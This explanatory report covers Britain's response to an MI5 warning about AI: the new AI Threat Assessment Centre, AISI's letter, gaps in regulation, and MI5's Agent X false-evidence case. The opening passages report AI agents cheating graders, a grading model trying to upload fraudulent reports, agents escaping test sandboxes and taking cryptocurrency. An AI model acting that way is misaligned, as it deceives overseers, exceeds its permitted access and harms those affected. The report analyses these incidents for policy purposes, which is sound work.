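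The hospital case fits this explanation. The automated grader did not consistently flag the model's conduct as a problem, and marked some of its answers correct. When a company relies on AI to check AI, both can have the same fault. On 6 October one of OpenAI's graders itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

If Bengio is right, these incidents are engineering faults in the training as well as the sandbox. The training faults are harder to fix than an open network connection, because nobody has a complete method for training a model not to cheat. OpenAI says it has improved its grading, which should help, but training with a better grader also gives the model practice at finding whatever the grader still misses.

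The models' written reasoning is some of the most worrying evidence. In the hospital case, it repeatedly raised the question of whether the model's actions were "ethical" before the model went ahead. In the cryptocurrency case, it described the money as "effectively abandoned". These passages suggest that the models had enough information to recognise the limits, so clearer instructions alone might not have stopped them. However, a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acts.

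Loss of control in the strict sense would require more than this, such as agents copying themselves to computers their developer couldn't reach, or continuing to work after people had tried to shut them down. The second escape at OpenAI comes closest, because it followed a clean-up, but agents still trying to win the test might well have done the same without aiming to avoid human control. The incidents also don't show an AI system out-thinking people in general, which is what McCallum feared. The agents succeeded partly because people had made avoidable mistakes and weren't watching.

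If faulty sandboxes are the whole problem, incidents should become rare as companies repair them. The 6 October case happened after OpenAI had restricted internet access, which suggests that containment limits the damage without removing the tendency to misbehave. More encouragingly, OpenAI disclosed that case within ten days, whereas most of the others took months to be disclosed.

Stronger models will be harder to contain because they can find weaknesses their developers overlooked, so the speed of progress matters too. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. If AI does more of the work of building AI, people will have less time to check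 each step, and a fault in one model could affect the next.

Byrne asked Anthropic for the parts of METR's report that it had removed before publication. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing information could speed up other AI developers, though she accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to verify. That is a fair reason to keep the material from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a committee that could read it in private. Byrne made that point the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

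## What is MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre and what can it do?

The AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) that McCallum announced can only advise the rest of the government. It can't regulate AI companies or stop them from releasing a model, so it has to influence people who can. MI5 has said very little about the centre, but two older units inside MI5 give some idea of how it probably works.

### What MI5 has and hasn't disclosed

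According to Constantin, the centre draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. The agency's involvement suggests that the centre will look at how criminals, as well as terrorists and hostile states, use AI.

Some reports describe the centre as newly created in October, while others say MI5 launched it earlier in 2026. Both could be roughly right if a small team was already working when McCallum announced it.

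MI5 does not appear to have said who runs the centre, how many people work there or what it costs. It is also unclear whether the outside experts have moved there full time or only give advice. The centre's size matters because a dozen people could summarise what other agencies already know but would struggle to do original work on hacking, terrorism, biology and rogue AI all at once.

The day before the speech, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave Parliament a long statement on the government's AI security work. The statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), does not mention the centre, perhaps because ministers had left the announcement to McCallum. It lists the NCSC, AISI and the culture department as the bodies planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, so the centre may have no part in handling such an emergency.

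### The two older units

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) dates from June 2003, eight months after bombers killed 202 people in Bali. Parliament's intelligence committee had criticised MI5's assessment of the threat there. JTAC was meant to bring people from different agencies together to assess terrorism. Its staff come from 16 departments and agencies, according to Sky News' *How the UK's terror threat levels work* (2026).

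JTAC's best-known product is the national terrorism threat level, which the government has published since 2006. Other organisations act on it. NHS England, for example, publishes a notice whenever the level changes, in a series called *Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre UK Threat Level change letters*.

The threat level is a fairly crude forecast. It has been at "substantial", the middle of the five levels, or higher since 2006. JTAC has raised it to "critical", the highest, only four times, each time after an attack, an attempted attack or the discovery of a plot. The level is probably more useful as a guide to how much protection organisations should have in place.

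JTAC can also be wrong. In late May 2005 it lowered the threat level, which the government did not then publish. Six weeks later, suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network. Parliament's intelligence committee found that the decision had not been unreasonable, given the intelligence available at the time.

The unit for state threats is newer and less visible. According to MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*, it started in June 2017 and covers espionage, assassination, interference in democracy and threats to economic security. Its officers come from many departments. It reports to a board of senior officials, and the director general of MI5 is ultimately responsible for it. MI5 mentions no public threat level for this unit. The AI centre may well have a similar board, but MI5 has not confirmed this.

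The AI centre is not known to have published anything. Short public reports would be more useful than a single threat level for AI, because a hospital told that the "AI threat" had risen would not know whether to expect hackers, fake videos or a new disease. The NCSC already publishes such reports. One, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, combines classified intelligence with material from industry, universities and public sources.

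| Body | What it assesses | Known public output |
|---|---|---|
| JTAC | Terrorism, whatever the method | National terrorism threat level |
| State-threats unit | Hostile acts by foreign governments, whatever the method | None that MI5 mentions |
| AI Threat Assessment Centre | Threats involving AI, whoever is behind them | None so far |
| NCSC's assessment team | Cyber threats | Some of its assessments |
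| AISI | What AI models can do, and how well their safeguards work | Reports and test results |

As the table shows, MI5 defined its two older units by who is making the threat and the new one by the technology involved, so their work could overlap. If Iran used AI to hack a British hospital, the case would fall to the state-threats unit, the AI centre and the NCSC, whose assessment team calls itself "the authoritative voice on the cyber threat to the UK". MI5 hasn't said who would write the government's view. Without a rule, the new centre could add to the competing opinions it is supposed to settle.

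### How all-source assessment works

Khanna reported that the centre will write "all-source" assessments. Analysts writing these consider every kind of evidence together, including secret intelligence, police reports, technical tests and public information.

Suppose ministers want to know whether an extremist group is using AI to plan cyber attacks on hospitals. The analysts would first narrow the question, perhaps to whether the group will attempt such an attack within a year. They would then gather what the government knows. An informant might say that a member has boasted about it, and police might have found conversations with a chatbot on a suspect's laptop. AISI could say whether the chatbot's model is good at hacking, and the group's public posts might show whether it has ever mentioned hospitals.

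Next, the analysts judge how far to trust each item. The informant may have heard about the boast secondhand, and he may be exaggerating to earn his pay. The chatbot conversations are genuine, but the suspect may only have been curious.

Analysts also need to know whether their sources are independent. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that the group is planning an attack, and a report like the informant's is four times as likely to reach them if the plan is real as it would be if there were no plan. One report raises the chance to about 31%, and three independent reports raise it to about 88%. But if all three reports come from the same informant talking to three agencies, the chance is still only about 31%.

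In British intelligence assessments, a 31% probability is "unlikely" and an 88% probability is "highly likely", so the mistake would reverse the conclusion. Agencies can easily make it because they keep their informants' identities secret even from one another. A joint centre can catch it, provided its analysts are allowed to know enough about where each report came from.

Finally, the analysts consider other explanations, such as empty boasting, and agree on a judgement. They give a probability and, separately, their confidence in it. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might have low confidence in a 50% chance that a secret weapons programme exists, because the next report could change the figure completely. A minister who hears only "50%" can't tell these cases apart, and in the second it may be worth paying for more intelligence before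 deciding.

### How its work differs from AISI's

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists who study what models can do. The new centre assesses what hostile people want to do and are doing. The government needs both kinds of work, because a threat requires someone with the intention and the means. AISI might find that a model gives good advice on a dangerous subject when no terrorist is asking for it, or MI5 might find a terrorist relying on a model that gives bad advice.

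Counter-terrorism analysts usually learn about a new method after someone has tried it. By working with AISI, the centre might learn about a dangerous ability while only the developer and a few testers have the model. Narayan said that the government had worked with the AI companies and the United States to keep AISI's access to the most powerful models before their release. But Narayan's statement does not mention any law that guarantees this access, so it could end if a company or the American government changed its mind.

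The centre can use MI5's own cases to assess how terrorists use chatbots for reconnaissance. McCallum said AI had not been misused for biological weapons, so on that subject the centre will have to rely mostly on AISI's tests and on scientists. MI5 can also say that it knows of no plots, but that is reassuring only if it would probably have found one.

The centre will also have to rely on others if it assesses AI systems that act outside human control. Evidence about such systems comes from tests and from companies' records of what their models did, and MI5 has no special access to either.

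### "A single version of the truth"

Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth". Without it, departments might offer competing views, according to Constantin.

There is a good case for this, because a minister who receives three conflicting papers can choose the one that supports a decision they have already made. A department that promotes the AI industry may also play down a danger, while one that wants a larger security budget may exaggerate it. Farah Pandith told the Council on Foreign Relations that the centre made sense because threats such as AI-generated propaganda evolve so fast.

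An agreed view can hide disagreement. If half the centre's analysts put the chance of an event at 10% and the other half at 70%, the average is 40%, which none of them believes. A minister who saw only that figure would not learn that the analysts were split, or what evidence might settle the argument. Experts are divided on AI and biological weapons, particularly about how much practical skill an attacker needs.

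Britain's best-known intelligence failure of recent decades involved a view that officials had agreed on. In September 2002 the government published a dossier that presented Iraq as having chemical and biological weapons. It was based on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review of the intelligence and reported in July 2004.

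The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion, but it did find that some of MI6's sources were unreliable and that the dossier left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. Without them, readers would have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was.

The review also described a disagreement that did not appear in the dossier. Brian Jones, who led a team of weapons experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff, thought some of the dossier's wording was too certain. His superiors overruled his team because of a new MI6 report, which the team was not allowed to see. MI6 withdrew that report in July 2003 as unreliable. Butler concluded that the experts should have been shown it.

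This supports McCallum's plan in one way, because Jones's team lacked access to the evidence and a joint centre is supposed to give specialists that access. But specialists can share evidence without reaching the same conclusion. If the AI centre's biologists disagree with its terrorism analysts, ministers should hear about it.

Writing down the disagreement may not be enough, though, because a dissent helps only if the people making the decision read it and take it seriously. An American assessment in October 2002 judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, with a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau was right, but Congress still authorised the war within days.

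The government appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis after Butler recommended it. The NCSC's assessment team now belongs to a successor body that works on analysts' methods and standards across government. The AI centre will probably follow the same standards, which should make it more careful with words like "likely". McCallum's phrase was off the cuff, and he may only have meant that departments should start from the same facts. That would be sensible, but applying the phrase to forecasts about AI would be a mistake, because nobody knows the truth yet.

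It will be hard to tell whether the centre's assessments are any good. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) examines three tests that agencies use and finds all of them imperfect: whether analysts followed proper methods, whether they were right, and whether their work affected a decision. Accuracy will be especially hard to judge. Inspectors could search Iraq to check claims about its weapons, but if the centre warns of a biological attack that never comes, the warning may have been wrong or may have led someone to prevent the attack.

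### What the centre can't do

The centre's assessments are advisory. MI5 has no power to license AI companies, fine them or block a release, and its officers can't arrest anyone. When McCallum spoke, ministers had little legal power to act in its place. In the Cabinet Office announcement of 12 October, Narayan told companies "do not release the system" if they could not control the risks, but this was only a request. He said the government would legislate "wherever necessary", but at that point he was only considering changes to a cyber security bill.

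The lack of legal duties also limits what the centre can find out. Companies hold much of the best evidence of misuse and of rogue agents, and the centre's assessments will lack whatever they don't share. MI5 can seek a warrant to obtain someone's messages, but only if it already suspects them.

The centre can still be useful if its assessments change what others do. If it concluded that terrorists were more likely to use open-weight models than commercial chatbots, ministers would have more reason to make checks on DNA orders compulsory and less reason to rely on AI companies' filters. The police might also search suspects' computers for downloaded models.

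## What was the Cabinet told, and what has the government done?

It is still unclear what intelligence chiefs told the Cabinet about AI in October 2026, when any briefing took place and who spoke. By early December the government had promised money, started several studies and called for an international agreement, but none of its new measures on AI was yet law. A committee of MPs has listed ten gaps in Britain's rules. Perhaps the most serious is that no minister can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

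### What ministers heard

The Cabinet meets in private, and the government normally keeps its minutes closed for about 20 years. Outsiders usually learn about a briefing from an official summary or from people who talk to reporters anonymously. Anonymous accounts can be accurate, but ministers have reasons to describe a meeting selectively, whether or not they want strict rules. McCallum's speech is a better guide to what MI5 thought that month, though he could presumably tell ministers about cases he couldn't describe in public.

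Narayan, the AI minister, now attends Cabinet. He said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that Burnham gave him the seat because the government's first responsibility is to keep the country safe. MPs were already trying to find out what he was telling his colleagues. Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the committee chairman, in a letter on 23 September that he had not written to the Cabinet about AI regulation the week before. He enclosed an article he had written for The Times instead, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

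The best published record of what the prime minister himself was being told is a letter from AISI, which he released on 30 November. That day he told MPs that his warning also drew on conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

### The measures of 12 October

The day before McCallum's speech, Narayan announced measures at a science and technology incubator run by Imperial College London. The Cabinet Office said the government would use AI more widely in cyber defence and look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government would also study how to report AI incidents and near misses, and prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents.

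Only the work on cyber defence had got past planning. The two pilots had already found more than 1,000 possible flaws. The government wanted to extend the programme, and it doesn't need a new law to search its own systems.

Ministers would "explore" changes to the bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from risks linked to AI, including loss of control. The bill could therefore cover the danger McCallum was most tentative about.

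A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Pilots report near-collisions so that others can learn from them before there is a crash. The AI equivalent might be an agent that escapes from a test and does no damage before staff stop it. Near misses are more common than disasters, so investigators can spot a pattern sooner.

But a company has to notice a near miss before it can report one, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose most of its incidents. Companies also have to be willing to report. If every report led to bad headlines, they might look less hard for near misses, so a scheme would probably work better if early reports could stay confidential. The government said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out.

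The NCSC and AISI are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which the government said could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it usually plans for. Suppose an American company's agents got into the networks of several British hospitals on a Saturday night. Somebody would have to work out that AI was responsible, find the company and persuade it to shut the agents down. Meanwhile, each hospital would have to decide whether to disconnect its network. A good plan would at least settle who makes these decisions and who to call, even if ministers couldn't order the company to act.

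The government also promised to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. It said details would follow "in the coming months".

Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. They clearly didn't yet go far enough to protect against an AI company's mistakes, because most of them committed the government only to consider acting. In the government's defence, Burnham had been prime minister only since July, and a badly designed reporting law could be worse than a delay of a few months.

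### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest Britain has to a new law in this area, but it is mainly about cyber security and is still going through Parliament. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that cut corners would face bigger fines.

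These duties fall on the organisations that suffer attacks. If an AI agent broke into a water company, the company would have to report it, but the government's summary includes no such requirement for the agent's developer. The water company might not know that AI was involved. A developer can often see what its agent did step by step, so a reporting law that leaves developers out would miss much of the best evidence.

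The bill's tests for a serious incident measure disruption, such as how many people lost a service and for how long. If an AI agent quietly got into a power company's network and left without breaking anything, the incident might not count as serious, though officials would want to know about it. The near-miss work could fill this gap if ministers turn it into an amendment.

The current bill may not cover government services either. Four days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government promised an amendment, but it would only commit the government to reviewing whether the rules should apply to those services. A department that pays millions of people's benefits could therefore have weaker legal duties than a private water company for some time. Ministers don't need a law to make their own departments report attacks, but a legal duty would be harder for a later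 government to drop quietly.

The table shows how far each measure at home had got.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More use of AI to find flaws in government systems | Under way, and needs no new law |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposed law, still before Parliament |
| Extra protection against AI risks under the bill | Study |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Study |
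| Response to incidents involving AI agents | Study by the NCSC and AISI |
| Cyber rules for government services | Proposed amendment, which would commit ministers to a study |
| Support for AI verification | Promise, with details to follow |
| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Announced on 30 November, and needs no new law |

The Budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The announcement doesn't divide the £500 million between these purposes, so it doesn't show how much will go to AISI's testing and how much to ordinary repairs of old council computers. The National Cyber Action Plan, which the government was due to publish on 9 December, may give more detail.

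### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, five weeks after its first hearing on AI safety. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Burnham's Labour Party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an attack by the opposition.

The MPs' case for new rules is partly economic. They cite estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The higher figure would be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year, which implies about £12 billion for the lower one. They argue that Britain will get these gains only if people trust AI, and that agents breaking out of tests have damaged that trust. This is plausible, but the estimates don't show how much of the gain depends on trust. Badly designed rules could also slow the use of AI.

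Britain has not agreed which harms from advanced AI are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, and this affects all the other gaps. Companies therefore set their own thresholds, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for biological risk. Agreeing on public thresholds will be hard because, according to Rough, there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The committee thinks a government that answers to Parliament should make the decision.

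Five of the gaps limit what the government can find out:

- AISI has no legal right to test a model.
- Nobody has to check companies' safety claims independently.
- Companies don't have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
- They don't have to report incidents.
- Employees who reveal dangers have too little legal protection.

AISI's lack of a right to test is probably the most important of these. It has had access to leading models because companies have chosen to provide it. The committee warned that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". A company that was late for a launch could give AISI two days instead of two weeks, or an earlier version of the model, or nothing. AISI and MI5's new centre would then have to rely on the company's own tests.

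Protection for whistleblowers matters for the same reason. If a company hides a problem from its testers, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it.

Three more gaps concern what the government can stop. It has no power to restrict or halt the release of a model. If AISI tested a model and concluded that it could give an unskilled person serious help with a biological weapon, but the company's experts disagreed, AISI could warn ministers, and ministers could ask the company to wait. The company could still release the model without breaking any law on AI safety.

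As well as a power over releases, the committee wants stronger controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped during a test.

It also calls for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, chiefly open-weight models. Any check on these models has to come before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

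The last gap is in liability, the rules on who pays when AI causes harm. If an AI agent wrecked a British company's records, the company might struggle to show whether the developer, the customer using the agent or someone else was at fault. A developer that expected to pay would have more reason to prevent the damage. But the threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

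To fix all of this, the committee thought Britain might need several measures rather than a single law: specific rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, new offences for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty would be the most flexible, because developers would have to keep up with new dangers without waiting for Parliament to name each one. But companies and courts might spend years arguing about what it required.

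### AISI's letter

The AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November, and he published it the next day. The Institute warned that AI companies are speeding up progress by using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knows how to make sure much stronger models will be safe.

Burnham read two passages from AISI to the Liaison Committee, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far the acceleration would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but again said it was highly uncertain.

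The coverage omitted some of this caution. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributed to AISI the statement that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after the quotation ends. The passage he had just read called the prospect uncertain and did not say that it had come closer.

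AISI seems to have had grounds for concern. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, gives some of the figures. OpenAI said each of its researchers directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development, with people only supervising, up from less than 1% in February.

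These are the companies' own figures, and they measure activity better than progress. A twelvefold rise in agents' hours doesn't mean twelve times as much research, because agents can spend hours on something that fails. Without help, OpenAI's agents still could not finish more than half of the research tasks lasting several hours. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI valued its agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares. That shows how much computing the company was willing to devote to agents, but the spending could turn out to be inefficient.

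The growth in agents also makes supervision harder. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. If each took one action a minute, and a person needed ten seconds to check it, Anthropic would need 5,000 people checking at all times. In practice, companies use AI to monitor AI, and OpenAI's experience shows that the monitoring system can also have faults.

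Faisal quotes AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, as telling Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. If they are right, no company could yet comply with a law that simply ordered it to build obedient models.

The weak point in AISI's argument is that AI might also speed up safety research. If AI sped up safety research and model-building equally, control might not fall behind. But companies can easily measure whether a new model is more capable, and measuring its safety is much harder, so there is some reason to expect capability to gain more. AISI's description, "highly uncertain", seems about right.

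Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no numbers, so the totals could be small. The NCSC's warning on 24 November may also have prompted more reports. The figure is consistent with a large rise in attacks but doesn't prove one.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main response was international. Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four principles:

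1. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Most governments could probably accept these principles in general terms, but disagreements will come when negotiators try to make them specific. AISI says no developer can fully meet the first principle today. Negotiators would have to say what a developer should do until it can, such as keeping the model inside the company or stopping its training.

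The principle about independent checks has a similar problem. Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a phrase that his office left out of its published list. Embedded experts would see much more than visitors, but they need to be free to publish what they find. Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had removed parts of an evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham replied that people in the companies were worried too and had told him that "intervention is needed".

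The fourth principle may be the hardest for the G20 to agree on. Burnham said developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Taken literally, that would rule out releasing powerful open-weight models, since a developer can't choose who downloads them. The committee pointed out that Chinese companies produce more and more of these models. Either China would have to accept limits on a successful part of its industry, or the compact would have to be vague about the models that are hardest to control.

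AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. The Straits Times reported that the leaders' summit under Britain's presidency is in November 2027, and that Burnham accepted the world couldn't wait until then. AISI's letter gave him a reason to hurry, because AISI had found that the strongest new models' hacking abilities were growing even faster than it had estimated in February, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

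### International principles first, or a British law now?

The main argument for starting abroad is that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's legal reach, as the committee acknowledged. Narayan argued that open models make it impossible for one country to isolate itself. A British ban on releasing a model would not stop someone in Britain from downloading it from a foreign website.

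Britain would also take a risk by legislating alone. A company that disliked the new law might delay its products here or share less with AISI, which depends on companies' goodwill. That risk is easy to exaggerate, though, because the EU already regulates many of the same companies and they still do business there.

Britain has tried agreeing on principles first. In November 2023 it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the dangers of advanced AI. It set up AISI the same month, and several companies later made voluntary promises about safety. These efforts achieved a good deal, and Burnham credited Rishi Sunak, the prime minister at the time, with creating the institute. But three years later the committee found that companies still had no legal duty to give AISI access or report incidents, and another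 set of principles could easily have the same result.

Pressure for a British AI law had been growing before McCallum spoke. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The next day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach.

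The two demands are linked through Alex Sobel, the MP behind the bill, who also chairs the human rights committee. They are quite different, though, because a regulator could let companies build stronger models under supervision, while a ban would stop them from trying. The government's rejection of the ban therefore does not address the call for a regulator.

In his October speech, Narayan made an argument for institutions that could also support a law. He said Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, until it created an inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. The comparison is a good one, but AISI is in the opposite position. It has plenty of expertise but no law to enforce, whereas the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's invitation.

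Some of the gaps the committee identified depend much less on international agreement than others. Parliament could require companies that do business in Britain to report serious incidents and to let AISI test their models before release. Several of these companies have large offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Because these duties are about sharing information, Parliament could impose them before deciding how much risk is acceptable. It could also legislate to protect whistleblowers, at least those who work in Britain.

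Parliament could also create a power to halt releases, which would give ministers some influence over companies that want British customers. The power would need an agreed threshold and a quick way to appeal. A halt in Britain alone would do little against a model on sale everywhere else, so an agreement that included the United States and China would add most here. It would make sense for Britain to legislate on disclosure now while negotiating on limits, and it would be in a better position to ask other countries to require incident reports if it already did so itself.

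The committee wants work on both. It published a call for evidence on a global convention alongside its report, and Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed many of the committee's. The two sets overlap most on incident reporting and independent checks. Burnham's don't mention liability or whistleblowers, and they state that people should be able to "step in" but don't specify who would have the power to do so. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee's report, so a formal reply is due by about 18 January 2027.

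## How far can outsiders check MI5's warning?

Outsiders can check only parts of MI5's warning. Court cases and tests of AI models provide evidence about some of McCallum's claims, but the intelligence behind them is secret. Three official bodies can see secret material, but it is unclear whether any of them has examined what he said about AI. They depend on MI5 to be truthful, and in a recent case it gave false information to courts and to its watchdog. Other intelligence services have issued similar warnings, but they probably share many of MI5's sources.

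### What a security chief knows and wants

Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to test a surprising claim. McCallum often can't, because an informant's report might reveal who the informant is, and details of a plot might spoil a trial. The lack of published evidence therefore doesn't mean he has none, but without it readers can't tell whether a warning is well founded.

McCallum also has reasons to sound alarmed whatever the evidence. MI5 competes with hospitals and schools for public money. Dominic Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, wrote two days after the speech that part of its primary mission is to survive in a "cutthroat public spending environment". A warning can also deter terrorists, who may stop trusting chatbots if they hear that MI5 has caught others using AI, even if it has caught only two or three. McCallum also openly wanted people outside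 government to act. He called for a "team of teams", which Farah Pandith of the Council on Foreign Relations took to mean an effort by the whole of society, including AI companies.

McCallum also has a reason to warn because the public will blame MI5 for an attack it didn't foresee, but few people remember a warning that came to nothing. Suppose a missed attack would bring him ten times as much criticism as a false alarm. He could then expect less criticism if he warned whenever he thought the chance of an attack was above 1 in 11. That might be sensible for the country too, since an attack is far worse than an unnecessary precaution. But a warning given on that basis would not mean he thought an attack was likely.

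Some of his remarks went against these interests, which makes them easier to believe. He said that nobody had yet misused AI for biological weapons, although hinting at a secret plot would have made a bigger story. He also played down a threat that the prime minister had just raised. After Burnham talked on a podcast about the impact of Russian propaganda on the 2016 Brexit referendum, McCallum remarked that the "Russian trolls who didn't appear to do all that much" would be delighted to be front-page news again. Adler had never seen a head of MI5 come closer to publicly rebuking a serving prime minister.

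### Who can see MI5's secrets

| Body | Members | Main job | Could it test the AI warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee | MPs and peers | Examines the intelligence agencies' policies, spending and operations | Yes, by questioning McCallum in private and asking for the evidence |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Judges and senior lawyers | Decides complaints against the agencies | Only if the warning mattered to a complaint |
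| Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) | Senior judges, supported by inspectors | Approves the most intrusive warrants and inspects the use of surveillance and informants | Only in part, for example when MI5 cites a suspect's use of AI to justify a warrant |

The committee is the obvious body to check the warning. It has examined threat assessments before, as it did over the Bali and London bombings, though only after the attacks. It could ask how many of MI5's cases involved AI and in how many AI made a difference, then publish the totals without identifying anyone. Its independence is limited because the prime minister nominates its members and can keep sensitive passages out of its reports, and ministers can withhold some information from it.

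The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has questioned AI companies and officials in public, but it has no similar right to see intelligence.

### The case of Beth

The best recent evidence on how reliable MI5's formal statements are comes from a case unrelated to AI, involving a right-wing extremist and MI5 informant known in court as Agent X. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a BBC investigation that found he had abused two former partners. To terrorise one of them, known as Beth, he told her that he worked for MI5.

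The government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming X. An MI5 witness told the court that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. This was untrue, because an MI5 media officer had told a BBC journalist that X was an informant. MI5 gave the same false account to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where Beth was suing the service.

IPCO had nearly exposed this when its inspectors found, correctly, that MI5 had broken the policy. MI5 denied it and pointed to the same false evidence that misled the High Court, which helped persuade IPCO to remove the finding. IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Office* explains that it did so partly because the journalist's own court statement did not say that MI5 had confirmed X's role.

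The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *BETH v Security Service* (2025) records that the truth came out because the journalist had kept notes and recordings. MI5 then commissioned two investigations. According to the press summary of the High Court's *HM Attorney General v BBC* (2025), the investigations found mistakes but no deliberate attempt to mislead. The judges weren't satisfied. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* reported that they had the impression the facts had to be "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5", and that they recommended a further investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

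MI5 settled Beth's claim before that investigation finished. In a statement of 17 March 2026 (MI5, 2026), McCallum said the settlement involved no admission of liability. He apologised for the distress that MI5's "mistakes in this litigation" had caused her. He said the service had relied on "incorrect evidence" and that its record keeping "fell well short of the standard of professionalism that we expect".

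The investigators' report, published on 16 July, was harsher. Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, found "serious and systemic failures". The officer who spoke to the journalist "knew throughout what he had done yet failed to report it", and others at MI5 also knew. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) adds that MI5 wrongly assured the watchdog more than once that it had kept to its policy. McCallum's reference to "incorrect evidence" in his March statement was accurate, but he did not disclose that some of his staff had known the truth.

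*UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reports that Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight. McCallum replied that MI5 recognised the seriousness of its failings "without hesitation". He has started a programme of changes, which IPCO will inspect. *Σκάνδαλο στην MI5* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of the BBC's reporting, mentions resignations and disciplinary proceedings at MI5.

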